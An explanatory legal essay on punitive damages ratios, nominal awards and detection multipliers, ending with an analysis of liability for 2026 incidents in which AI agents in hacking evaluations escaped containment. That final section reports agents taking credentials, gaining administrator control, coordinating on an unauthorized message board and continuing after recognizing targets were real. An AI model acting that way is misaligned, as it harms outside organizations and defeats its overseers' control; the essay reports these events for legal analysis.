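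A one-dollar verdict does not guarantee a six-figure limit on punitive damages. Murphy cited an earlier Eighth Circuit decision that upheld $1.25 million in punitive damages on a nominal award for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone like a broker to act in a client's interest.

Courts can also allow larger punitive awards to plaintiffs who lost nothing than to those who lost a little. The Eighth Circuit allowed JCB $108,750 for a trespass that did no damage. Two years later, it allowed only $54,750 in *Quigley*, the case of the harassed tenant, because her compensation was more than nominal, although her landlord had behaved at least as badly as the bank. If courts set the ratio aside for one-dollar verdicts, a plaintiff with a modest loss has some reason to ask for one dollar instead of compensation.

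### Four ways to limit the award

Judges have used four methods in place of the ordinary ratio, often more than one at a time.

Every appeals court discussed here correctly agreed that the single-digit limit makes no sense for nominal damages. But removing that limit does not supply another. Reprehensibility helps a judge decide that a bank's unauthorized entry was worse than a careless one, but it does not determine a dollar amount. A court that relied on reprehensibility alone would have to approve almost any amount the jury chose for a serious wrong.

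**Comparing other nominal awards** is the method the Third Circuit endorsed and the Fifth Circuit used in the strip-search case. It gives defendants some notice and treats similar conduct alike, but there are few cases to compare, and an early figure can shape later ones for no good reason. In *Mendez v. County of San Bernardino*, another nominal-damages case, the Ninth Circuit approved cutting the punitive award from $250,000 to $5,000 for a false arrest and an illegal search. Together with *Williams*, that suggests a range of $5,000 to $15,000 for an unlawful search, while the Jacques received $100,000 for a trespass that left tracks in the snow. Someone comparing only trespass cases or only search cases would miss this difference. Midpage's *State of Arizona v. ASARCO* lists *Mendez* as partly overruled in 2014, so the *Mendez* figure may no longer be a safe guide.

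A court has good reason to defer to a modest cap that a legislature has set for the specific wrong the defendant committed, because the cap is public and elected officials chose it. Title VII also puts punitive and compensatory damages under one limit, so a plaintiff cannot raise the total by proving less harm. The drawback is that courts that treat every award within the cap as constitutional stop asking whether the case was one of the worst. ASARCO paid the maximum although the jury found no compensable harm. General caps on punitive damages give weaker guidance. Missouri later adopted one that allows $500,000 or five times the judgment, whichever is greater, and the same limit applies to a fraud, a beating or a trespass.

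A judge could estimate the value of the injury and apply the ordinary ratio to it, which the last column of the table does in reverse. Colloton came close to this when he counted the loss from the conversion. Whether the method is fair depends on why the jury awarded only a dollar. The law had no good way to price the Jacques' right to exclude, so an estimate would fill a gap. Aguilar's jury could have awarded money for distress and did not, so a judge who valued her distress at $33,333 would contradict the verdict. The estimate is also likely to be a guess, and a judge who already thinks the award reasonable can easily choose a number that justifies it.

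The most defensible approach is probably to follow a specific and modest cap where one exists, and otherwise to compare the dollar amounts of awards for equally serious conduct. Estimates are most useful when they measure the defendant's gain, since the money a trespasser saved is often easier to prove than the value of an owner's refusal. Missouri criminal law already lets courts fine a corporation up to double its gain from the offense.

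### Where one dollar supports nothing

Many plaintiffs never reach these questions, because the law governing their claim bars punitive damages without actual loss. In 1997 Bablitch described the courts that allow punitive damages on a nominal award as a minority. *Jacque* made an exception only for intentional trespass to land and left *Barnard* in place for other wrongs. *Barnard* was a libel case, so if it still governs libel, a Wisconsin jury could not have awarded Penn Ridge more than its one dollar for the emails.

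Other courts also bar punitive damages in trespass cases when the jury awards only nominal damages. Payne, a judge on Mississippi's Court of Appeals, described a 1999 case in which the jury awarded a business $3,000 in nominal damages against a construction company that had trespassed. The trial judge then refused to let the jury consider punitive damages because it had awarded only nominal damages. Courts have allowed ratios above 100:1 in some cases where total compensation was less than $3,000, so the classification of the award as nominal mattered more than its amount.

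Federal law also varies on whether a plaintiff needs actual damages to win punitive damages. The Fifth Circuit requires them under the Fair Housing Act, but not under Title VII or for a constitutional violation. In *Lincoln v. Case*, a Fifth Circuit housing case, the $55,000 punitive award was therefore possible only because the plaintiff also won $500 in compensation. The First Circuit once threw out punitive damages in a job-discrimination case because the plaintiff had received no compensation and had not requested nominal damages in time.

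The bar sensibly keeps trivial quarrels out of court and gives judges a loss to measure the punishment against. But it does this by excusing defendants whose victims have no real loss to show, however outrageous the wrong, such as a trespasser who does a halfpenny's worth of damage. A state worried about runaway awards can set a dollar limit instead, as Wisconsin has since done. Its cap never falls below $200,000, which would allow the Jacques' full $100,000 award.

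Proof of a small loss can help a plaintiff in one state and hurt her in another. In a state that bars punitive damages when the plaintiff wins only nominal damages, a $50 repair bill may allow the jury to award them. In a court that follows *Jester*, the same bill turns her nominal award into a compensatory one, and she must then rely on the small-harm exception to recover more than $450 in punitive damages.

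## Harm that is hard to detect or hard to price

Besides a small loss, *Gore* gives two grounds for a higher ratio: an injury that is hard to detect, and noneconomic harm that is hard to value in money. Neither depends on how much the plaintiff lost. A company that secretly cheats thousands of people may cost one of them $50 and another $500,000, and either could argue that the company expected to get away with it. Economists have a formula that converts this argument into a dollar amount. But in *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument while repeating the *Gore* language, so it is unclear how far the hard-to-detect ground still supports a higher ratio.

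### Unnoticed injuries, unknown culprits and claims nobody brings

A wrongdoer can escape liability in at least three ways:

- The victim never notices the injury. Calandrillo, in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, gives the example of a factory whose low-level pollution is difficult for its victims to detect.
- The victim notices the injury but does not know who caused it. A driver whose brakes fail may blame the wet road if the manufacturer has concealed a defect.
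- The victim knows what happened and who did it, but the loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit. Calandrillo's example is the bedbug case, *Mathias*.

The exception in *Gore* for injuries that are hard to detect fits the factory's neighbors best. The driver would do better to cite the language in *Exxon* about wrongdoing that is hard to detect, and the motel guests have to rely on the small-harm exception.

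Economists have no need for these distinctions, since all three situations reduce the wrongdoer's chance of having to pay.

### The detection multiplier

Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, for deterrence purposes, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo traces the underlying idea back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that punishment must increase to offset the chance of escape.

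The formula follows from one condition, that a wrongdoer should expect to pay as much as the harm he causes. Call the harm *H*, the probability that a court holds him liable *p*, and the total damages he then pays *D*. Before he acts, he expects to pay *p* × *D*. Setting that equal to *H* gives

*D* = *H* / *p*

The total includes compensation, which is *H*. Punitive damages are the rest, *H*/*p* − *H*, and dividing them by *H* gives the ratio:

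(1 − *p*) / *p*

*Deterrence and Damages*, an article on this "multiplier principle", gives the example of a violation with a 25 percent chance of punishment. The ideal penalty is four times the harm, so the punitive ratio is 3:1. If the wrongdoer is certain to pay, the ratio is zero.

Calandrillo uses the example of an oil company to show what goes wrong when damages are too low or too high. The company can ship its product in single-, double- or triple-hulled tankers. Each unit costs $20 to produce, and a spill does $100 of harm. The table adds up the costs of production and the safer hull and the expected cost of spills. The last two columns show the company's own costs under two liability rules. The figures for a company that pays only half the time are calculated from his.

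| Tanker | Added cost of hull | Chance of a spill | Full cost to society | Company's cost if it pays compensation half the time | Company's cost if it always pays compensation plus $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hull | $0 | 10% | $30 | $25 | $130 |
| Double hull | $4 | 3% | $27 | $25.50 | $57 |
| Triple hull | $10 | 2% | $32 | $31 | $52 |

The double hull is best for society. A company that pays for the harm it causes only half the time will choose the single hull, which saves it 50 cents a unit and costs society $3. Doubling the damages corrects this, because the company's expected costs then match society's. If the company always pays, adding $1,000 in punitive damages leads it to choose the triple hull and charge $52. Customers who value the product at $40 or $50 would then go without it, although supplying them would cost society only $27 a unit.

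The formula fits punitive damages law badly, as Calandrillo recognizes. He would award punitive damages against a defendant who escaped liability by sheer luck, even if the conduct was not egregious, whereas state law requires serious culpability. He also would not award them merely because the conduct was offensive. But the owners in *Jacque* were almost certain to discover the trespass, so under the formula Steenberg would have owed almost nothing beyond the one dollar and could have kept crossing fields whenever snow blocked the road. A defendant's chance of escaping liability may justify a larger award, but it cannot be the only ground for punitive damages.

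### What familiar ratios imply

If the chance of escaping liability were the only justification for a ratio, one could also use the formula to calculate the chance of liability from that ratio.

| Chance of liability | Total damages as a multiple of harm | Punitive ratio | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1:1 | Posner's illustration in *Mathias* |
| 10% | 10 | 9:1 | Top of the single-digit range |
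| 2.6% | 38.2 | 37.2:1 | Award in *Mathias* |
| 1% | 100 | 99:1 | Calandrillo's illustration |
| 0.7% | 146 | 145:1 | Award in *State Farm* |
| 0.002% | 50,000 | 49,999:1 | Estimate of the Utah courts |

A 9:1 limit is therefore high enough whenever the wrongdoer faces at least a 10 percent chance of paying. If the chance is lower, concealment is profitable on average. In *Mathias*, the difficulty of detection would explain the award by itself only if about one bitten guest in 38 could be expected to win damages. That rate is conceivable for a motel that gave refunds and told guests the insects were ticks, but Posner made no such estimate and had other reasons for the award.

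The probability is usually hard to establish because it depends on counting wrongs that nobody has found. *Gore* is an exception because the number of undisclosed sales, 983, was in evidence. If one buyer in 983 sued, the formula gives total damages of 983 times $4,000, or $3,932,000, close to the jury's $4 million in punitive damages. Counting only the fourteen Alabama buyers would give a punitive award of $52,000, a ratio of 13:1.

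### One case in 50,000

The Utah Supreme Court relied on the hidden-injury ground when it restored the $145 million award against State Farm in 2001. In *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual*, it quoted the *Gore* passage and accepted the trial judge's view that the injury was hard to detect and the potential harm large. It also cited an estimate that, because its conduct was clandestine, State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. State Farm challenged the court's other reasons for the ratio, such as the company's wealth, but not this estimate.

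The Utah court also drew on *Crookston*, its earlier case about a fraudulent insurer. There it was concerned that a company could calculate in advance whether fraud would be profitable if it expected to escape detection most of the time and knew that no court would exceed the customary ratio when it was caught.

If the chance of liability was one in 50,000, the formula gives total damages of $50 billion on the Campbells' $1 million in compensatory damages. The jury's $145 million punitive award was less than a third of 1 percent of that. Anyone who accepted both the estimate and the formula would have to conclude that the jury was extremely lenient.

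The estimate should not be used in the formula, though, because it concerned how often State Farm would be *punished*, while the formula uses the chance of having to pay at all. An insurer that underpays a claim and then makes up the difference after a complaint has not escaped liability, even if nobody ever punishes it.

The Campbells' loss was also unlikely to be typical. If the average victim of the company's practices lost $1,000, the other 49,999 cases would add about $50 million, a thousandth of the figure the formula gives when every victim's loss is $1 million. People with large losses are also more likely to sue, so the right probability for the Campbells is the chance that State Farm would get away with doing the same thing to someone in their position. That chance may still have been substantial, since the Campbells sued under an agreement with the two accident claimants, whose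 lawyers represented them and who would receive 90 percent of any verdict.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not discuss any of these problems. It treated the one-in-50,000 figure, like State Farm's wealth, as an argument for departing from "well-established constraints on punitive damages", and held that neither bore any relation to whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm. It objected to this kind of reasoning without disputing the number's accuracy. It did not explain how this fitted with the hidden-injury ground.

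Justice Ginsburg's dissent makes the result more uncomfortable, because it describes evidence that State Farm made "systematic" efforts to destroy documents that might reveal its scheme. While the Campbells' case was pending, an in-house lawyer told Utah managers at a meeting to search their offices and destroy old claims manuals and similar papers. At least one person there knew that the Campbells had requested such material. State Farm kept no records of bad-faith claims and said it had no records of its own punitive damages payments. The Campbells obtained a 1979 manual only because a former employee had kept a copy.

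Concealment like this makes liability less likely and also destroys the evidence of how unlikely it was. A court that demands a precise probability of liability will therefore tend to favor the defendants who concealed their conduct most thoroughly.

### What is left of the hidden-injury ground

*State Farm* probably did not abolish the hidden-injury ground, since the opinion had just restated it and the Court mentioned the odds of detection again in *Exxon*. More likely, the Campbells did not fit the ground. State Farm had hidden why it treated them as it did, but they knew they were hurt as soon as its lawyer suggested they sell their house. Their compensation was also large.

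If so, a plaintiff whose own injury was hidden can still argue for a higher ratio. But after *State Farm*, she can no longer multiply her loss by an estimate of how often the defendant escapes liability. This limit matters most when the compensation is large, since multiplying a million dollars soon produces an absurd sum.

The Utah Supreme Court was more cautious when the case came back. Nehring (2004), in *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*, wrote that ratios above single digits may be appropriate only where an egregious act caused little economic damage or where noneconomic harm was difficult to value. He left out injuries that are hard to detect, although they appear in the same parenthesis he was quoting. He gave no reason, but a court that the U.S. Supreme Court had just reversed would have been reluctant to try the argument again.

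### Where concealment raised the award

Concealment still helped the Campbells on remand. State Farm argued that the Supreme Court had limited punitive damages to the amount of compensation. The Court had said that the facts "likely would justify" an award near that amount, which Nehring read as "words of prediction, not direction". He allowed $9,018,780.75, nine times the compensation.

Nehring relied mainly on reprehensibility, including State Farm's deceit. A State Farm manager had told the adjuster to write that Todd Ospital, the driver who died, had been speeding to see a pregnant girlfriend. The girlfriend did not exist and Ospital had not been speeding. Nehring thought the company must have realized that such tactics might expose the Campbells to a judgment above their policy limit. He also stressed that State Farm had shown no remorse and, according to trial testimony, was "proud"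 of how it had treated them.

The 9:1 ratio is several times what the Supreme Court thought the facts would support, and it shows that a court can take concealment into account without using a multiplier. Trickery and deceit are among the *State Farm* reprehensibility factors. A judge who weighs a lie under those factors and then raises the ratio because of the same lie risks punishing the defendant for it twice.

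Concealment has less often justified an award above 9:1. The clearest example since 2003 is *Mathias*, where the court also relied on the small loss. In *Saccameno*, the 2019 mortgage case, the Seventh Circuit still listed a low probability of detection as a possible justification, but cut the award. A detection argument would have helped explain the 24.75:1 ratio in *Adeli*, but the Eighth Circuit relied on an earlier used-car verdict instead. So a plaintiff who wants a double-digit ratio probably needs a small loss as well as a hidden injury.

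A court could more directly help victims who know about the wrong but can't afford to sue by counting the cost of the lawsuit as part of their loss. An 1820 federal decision in Massachusetts let a jury include trial fees in a punitive award. The Campbells asked the Utah court for something similar on remand. Adding their legal fees, the part of the verdict above their policy limit and a small amount of special damages would have raised the compensation figure to $1,939,518.10 and lowered the original ratio from 145:1 to 75:1.

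Nehring refused, partly because he thought the Supreme Court had fixed the denominator and partly because Utah judges normally decide legal fees after the trial. A state could remove the second obstacle by changing its procedure, but the change would also help defendants if courts then treated the larger compensation figure as a reason for a lower ratio.

### Does a multiplier punish for harm to strangers?

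Suppose, as Calandrillo does, that Philip Morris caused $10 of harm to each of ten people and only one of them sued. The company would pay $10 in compensatory damages for $100 of harm, and would continue the conduct as long as it gained more than $10. The formula calls for $100 in total damages, of which $90 is punitive, a ratio of 9:1. But that $90 equals what the other nine people lost, so the multiplier looks like punishment for harm to nonparties.

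Calandrillo accepts this and blames the Supreme Court's rule. He argues that a multiplier does not violate due process, because the defendant knows what harm it has caused and is only paying for the times it escaped liability. But some of the ten may have had no valid claim, and the company cannot contest claims that nobody has brought.

A better answer is that the formula applies even if there are no other victims. Suppose the surgeon who damages a patient's nerve and falsifies her chart has done this only once. Her loss is $10,000, and she has a 10 percent chance of discovering the truth. If he owes only compensation, his expected payment is $1,000. Total damages of $100,000 raise his expected payment to $10,000, the harm he did to her. The higher award removes the advantage he gained by hiding her injury, so it does not punish him for harming anyone else.

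That makes it possible in principle to reconcile the multiplier with the nonparty rule. In practice, though, plaintiffs usually prove that detection is unlikely by showing how many other people the defendant hurt and how few of them sued, and jurors who hear those numbers may add up the losses. A judge could tell them to consider how likely the defendant was to get away with what it did to the plaintiff, and to leave other people's injuries to other lawsuits. That instruction would probably satisfy *Philip Morris*, although jurors may find the distinction hard to follow.

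Repeated awards are a more serious problem. If all 983 BMW buyers had sued after the first verdict and each had won the full multiplier, BMW would have owed about $3.9 billion for $3.9 million of harm. The multiplier is correct only if later victims are as unlikely to sue as the first one was, and a widely reported verdict makes them more likely to sue. Courts should therefore allow much less to plaintiffs who sue after the conduct becomes public. This is easier if judges treat a low chance of detection as a general reason for a higher award, as the Seventh Circuit has, than if they divide the damages by that chance.

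Scholars and judges disagree because, in Sharkey's terms, economists look at the societal harm and the Supreme Court looks at the individual harm. On the individual-harm view, the chance that the defendant would get away with the misconduct can still matter, but only because it was part of how the defendant wronged the plaintiff.

### Harm that is hard to price

The other ground in *Gore*, harm that is hard to price, covers harms such as an insult, an invasion of privacy or months of fear. An early example is the English case of *Benson v. Frederick* (1766), where the court upheld an award greater than the physical harm because the victim "was scandalized and disgraced".

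Nehring's opinion strongly supports the objection that juries can now award money for distress directly. The Campbells' harm was almost entirely emotional, yet he found that the difficulty of valuing it did not justify a ratio above single digits. The trial judge had explained in detail why the couple should receive $1 million ($600,000 for Curtis Campbell and $400,000 for his wife), so it is hard to call their harm impossible to price.

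The same finding also helped the Campbells because the Supreme Court had suspected that their compensation already contained some punishment. Nehring concluded that the trial judge had removed any such element. Plaintiffs who defend a large distress award as accurate can therefore resist a 1:1 limit, but they can't also argue that the harm was hard to price. If they call the award a guess, they can make that argument, but the defendant will answer that the guess probably included some punishment.

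Nehring went further and reasoned that conduct causing $1 million of distress is markedly more egregious than conduct causing $1 million of economic loss. This is doubtful as a general rule. A careless remark can devastate one person and barely affect another, and a fraud that wipes out a family's savings may be worse than such a remark. A larger distress award already raises the limit on punitive damages by increasing the ratio's denominator, so also using it as proof of blame counts it twice.

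Some harm is hard to price because the law does not allow damages for it. In the *Exxon Valdez* litigation, maritime law barred damages for emotional distress and for much of the fall in the value of fishing boats and permits. Calandrillo, who contributed to a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues that punitive damages should have made up for these losses, because a company that does not pay for part of the harm it causes has less reason to be careful. In *Exxon* the Court replied that punitive damages are mainly for retribution and deterrence, not compensation. But Calandrillo's argument is about deterrence, so the reply does not really answer it. If a state's law bars damages for a whole category of harm, a somewhat higher ratio of punitive damages to the recoverable damages seems reasonable, provided the conduct deserves punishment.

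This ground is most useful when the jury has awarded a modest sum for an affront. Posner relied partly on how hard the guests' emotional harm was to quantify when he approved a 37.2:1 ratio on $5,000 each. Courts apply the ground inconsistently. The Eighth Circuit allowed only 4:1 in *Quigley*, although the harm from a landlord's sexual advances is about as hard to value in money as any injury.

Suppose a landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom, and the tenant loses no money and finds the camera only after several months. One reasonable jury might award her $2,000 for the invasion of privacy and another $200,000. A 9:1 ratio would limit punitive damages to $18,000 in the first case and $1.8 million in the second, for identical conduct. A judge who recognizes that the compensatory damages are uncertain can allow more than 9:1 on the $2,000 award. By the same reasoning, the judge should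 allow considerably less than 9:1 on the $200,000 award.

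## What a small AI harm would have to show in court

The wrongdoers in the earlier cases were people, such as a motel manager, a car salesman or a landlord. In July 2026 two companies disclosed intrusions that no employee had ordered. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered the computers of outside organizations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. To win punitive damages, a victim would first need a legal claim that allows them and proof of serious fault by the people who ran the tests. Only then would the exceptions in *Gore* matter. They seem to fit these intrusions, because some victims had not noticed and some may have lost very little.

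### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measures how well its models can attack software by running them on computers that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. For one such test, it switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. In July 2026, agents got out of that test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21 and concluded that the agents had been looking for the test's answers.

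OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents running code on Hugging Face's production servers, taking credentials and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which seemed connected to the tests (summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The agents also used four accounts belonging to other people on other services and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

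Neither company gives a figure for the loss in these accounts, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the work involved: rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and reporting the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI's staff had seen warnings before the breach:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.
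- On June 27 a monitoring alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal server. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after that server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they had identified and told the software's developer.
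- On July 7 the hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

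Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about other activity on July 19. The next day, OpenAI staff matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face's and told the company.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on that week, according to METR's text as reposted by beSpacific (2026). Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of what managers knew in May and June.

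### The three organizations that Anthropic's models reached

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, which it did not name:

- The first was a company that shared its name with the fictional target of a test. In four runs a model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact.
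- The second was a security company. A model had published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 systems during the hour or so that it was online. One of them was the company's malware scanner, and the model used the credentials it obtained there to go further into the company's systems.
- The third ran an application that was open to the internet. The model compromised it but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

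Anthropic had told its models that the tests had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic says neither company knew this until late July, although the earliest incidents date to April. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all hacking tests on the first day of the review and notified the organizations four days later. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not estimate anyone's loss.

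### The suits filed so far

No organization whose systems the agents entered appears to have sued OpenAI or Anthropic by mid-November 2026, and no claim for punitive damages over these intrusions had become public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish records of the agents' actions and commit $100 million. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that neither demand is a lawsuit.

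Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. LASST describes its own harm as the staff time it spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

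California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Florida's attorney general also cited the breach in seeking an injunction against the company, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

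In any case, LASST would have trouble seeking punitive damages because it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which gives private plaintiffs injunctions and restitution but not damages. The state's computer-crime statute does allow punitive damages, but only the owner or lessee of the affected system or data can sue under it.

### Finding a claim that allows punishment

Trespass to land requires no loss, so the Jacques could win $100,000 in punitive damages with only $1 in nominal damages. Trespass to computers generally does require a loss, because courts treat it as trespass to chattels, meaning interference with movable property. Under section 218 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who meddles with another person's property without taking it is liable only if the meddling reduces the property's condition, quality or value, deprives the owner of its use for a substantial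 time, or injures the owner or something else the law protects. The drafters did not provide nominal damages for harmless meddling because they thought owners could use reasonable force to stop it.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to computers in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent six waves of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers, and kept going after Intel told him to stop. The court held, by four votes to three, that he had not committed trespass, because the messages neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. Intel also could not rely on the time its staff had spent trying to block the emails, because the majority thought it circular to treat the cost of preventing damage as the damage the tort requires.

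Kourosh Hamidi used an email system in the ordinary way, whereas the agents took control of servers. An organization that had to rebuild its machines could probably show impairment. An organization whose data a model only read, without slowing or altering anything, might have no trespass claim. Without a valid claim, it could not recover one dollar in nominal damages or any punitive damages.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over unauthorized access, but ordinarily only if losses reach at least $5,000 within a year. The Act defines loss broadly, including the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data. But it allows only compensatory damages and court orders, and does not provide for punitive damages. It also bars suits for negligent software design, and a developer might argue that this bar covers a claim over a badly contained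 model.

California's statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, is the most promising route. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. A federal judge held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2010) that the statute sets no minimum loss. A plaintiff can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered or deleted anything. If the violation was willful and the plaintiff proves oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, the court may add punitive damages.

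| Claim | Loss the plaintiff must show | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | None | Yes, in states that follow *Jacque* |
| Trespass to computers, under *Hamidi* | Damage to the system or impaired functioning | Yes, under general state law |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | $5,000 in a year, in the ordinary case | None provided |
| California Penal Code section 502 | Some damage or loss, with no minimum | Yes, for willful violations with oppression, fraud or malice |

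If the stolen material included trade secrets, federal and California law would allow extra damages for willful and malicious theft, but only up to twice the compensation. Because that limit keeps the ratio in single digits, the small-harm exception would be irrelevant.

Which state's law applies could matter too. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, but Anthropic's three organizations are unnamed and could be anywhere. The rest of this discussion assumes California law.

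### Whose state of mind counts

Some of the agents' records would look damning if a person had written them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". In all four of Anthropic's runs against the first company, the model eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway.

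A plaintiff cannot automatically attribute those thoughts to the developer. The law treats an employee's knowledge as the company's because the employee is a person acting on the company's behalf. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) states that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, which makes it closer to a tool. Courts could abandon that view, since the comment was not written with software in mind that divides up work and generates text about whether it has permission. But even if a court treated the model like an employee, an employee's malice alone does not make a company liable for punitive damages in California. An officer, director or managing agent must have authorized or ratified the act, personally committed the wrong, or knowingly kept an unfit employee in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Some states do allow punitive damages against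 employers for malicious acts that employees commit in the course of their work, so treating the model like an employee would matter more there.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this section in seeking to hold OpenAI responsible for the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The section also does not turn an accident into malice, so a developer may owe compensation but no punitive damages.

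So the plaintiff has to look at the people at the company. Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, malice includes "despicable conduct" carried out with a "willful and conscious disregard" of others' rights or safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretionary authority over corporate policy, and found that a manager in charge of eight stores qualified. The motel district manager in *Mathias* would have had a similar job. An engineer on call for security alerts probably would not qualify as a managing agent.

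#### A misconfigured test

Anthropic says the three intrusions came from a mistake about whether a test environment was connected to the internet. It admits that it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran and read the logs more thoroughly. These admissions would help a plaintiff prove negligence. A plaintiff could also argue that anyone who tells a capable model to break into computers must know what will happen if the containment fails.

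That argument probably does not reach conscious disregard. The motel in *Mathias* knew the bugs were in the rooms, while nobody at Anthropic is known to have realized the tests were online. California courts have distinguished strictly between a poor safeguard and an indifferent company. In the *Butte Fire Cases* (2018), an appeals court ruled out punitive damages against the utility Pacific Gas & Electric over a wildfire because flaws in the company's program for keeping trees away from power lines did not show conscious disregard of the danger.

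Evidence from inside the company could change this. If a manager had read the transcripts in April and let the tests continue, later victims would have a much better case than the first one. Anthropic stopped testing as soon as it found a possible intrusion, which counts against any claim that it ratified what the models had done.

A rule that depends on managers' knowledge can reward companies whose managers do not hear bad news. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a California appeals court partly addressed this problem by holding that a plaintiff need not identify one malicious executive if the wrong involved the whole organization. The U.S. Supreme Court later sent the case back for reconsideration under *State Farm*, so it can be cited only with caution. A plaintiff may do better to argue that managers who deliberately choose not to monitor a dangerous test show conscious disregard.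 The plaintiff would have to prove that the managers made that choice and did not just fail to think about it.

### The cost of responding

Even if a victim proves malice, the cost of investigating an intrusion can easily make the victim's loss too large for the small-harm exception, which has mostly helped plaintiffs with losses of $12,000 or less. Three engineers who each spend a 40-hour week on an incident, at an assumed $100 an hour, cost $12,000, not counting any forensic firm's fees.

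The plaintiff therefore needs some loss to have a claim, but every further hour of investigation raises its compensation and weakens its argument for a high ratio. A developer that calls the response costs exaggerated is helping the plaintiff show that the harm was small. Hugging Face also improved its alerts and added new controls, but those costs should not count for either side, because *Hamidi* suggests that the cost of preventing future intrusions is not damage from a past one.

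The exception fits bystanders better than the main targets. Someone whose exposed password an agent used may have spent an hour, worth perhaps $100, replacing it. The 14 other systems that ran the package Anthropic's model published may belong to people in the same position, although Anthropic has not described what happened to them. On a $100 loss, a 9:1 limit caps punitive damages at $900.

Posner gave three reasons for a high ratio on a small loss. One is the insult to a person's dignity, which is slight when a program runs on a company's scanner. Another is the cost of suing, which matters less than it did in *Mathias* because section 502 lets the court award attorney's fees. The third, that a wrongdoer could otherwise buy the right to continue, does apply here. If each of 15 system owners recovered $100, the total would be $1,500, too little to deter an AI developer. But this reason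 depends on the wrongdoer knowing what it is doing and finding it cheaper to continue, so it is weak against a company that stopped when it discovered the problem.

### Hidden injuries and voluntary disclosure

Anthropic's two unaware victims come closer to fitting *Gore*'s exception for hard-to-detect injuries than almost any plaintiff in the decided cases. Strangers had been inside their systems, in at least one case perhaps since April, and they learned of it only because Anthropic told them. Before that, they presumably had little chance of discovering the intrusion and tracing it to Anthropic.

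Applying a detection multiplier to a company that reports itself would discourage reporting. Suppose a victim loses $8,000 and has a 10 percent chance of ever finding out. The formula gives total damages of $80,000. If a developer that discovers the intrusion owes $80,000 whether it confesses or gets caught, confessing costs $80,000 and keeping quiet costs an expected $8,000. If developers that confess owe only the $8,000, the two choices cost the same on average, and a further penalty for concealment would make confessing cheaper. Courts should therefore apply the multiplier only to defendants who kept quiet.

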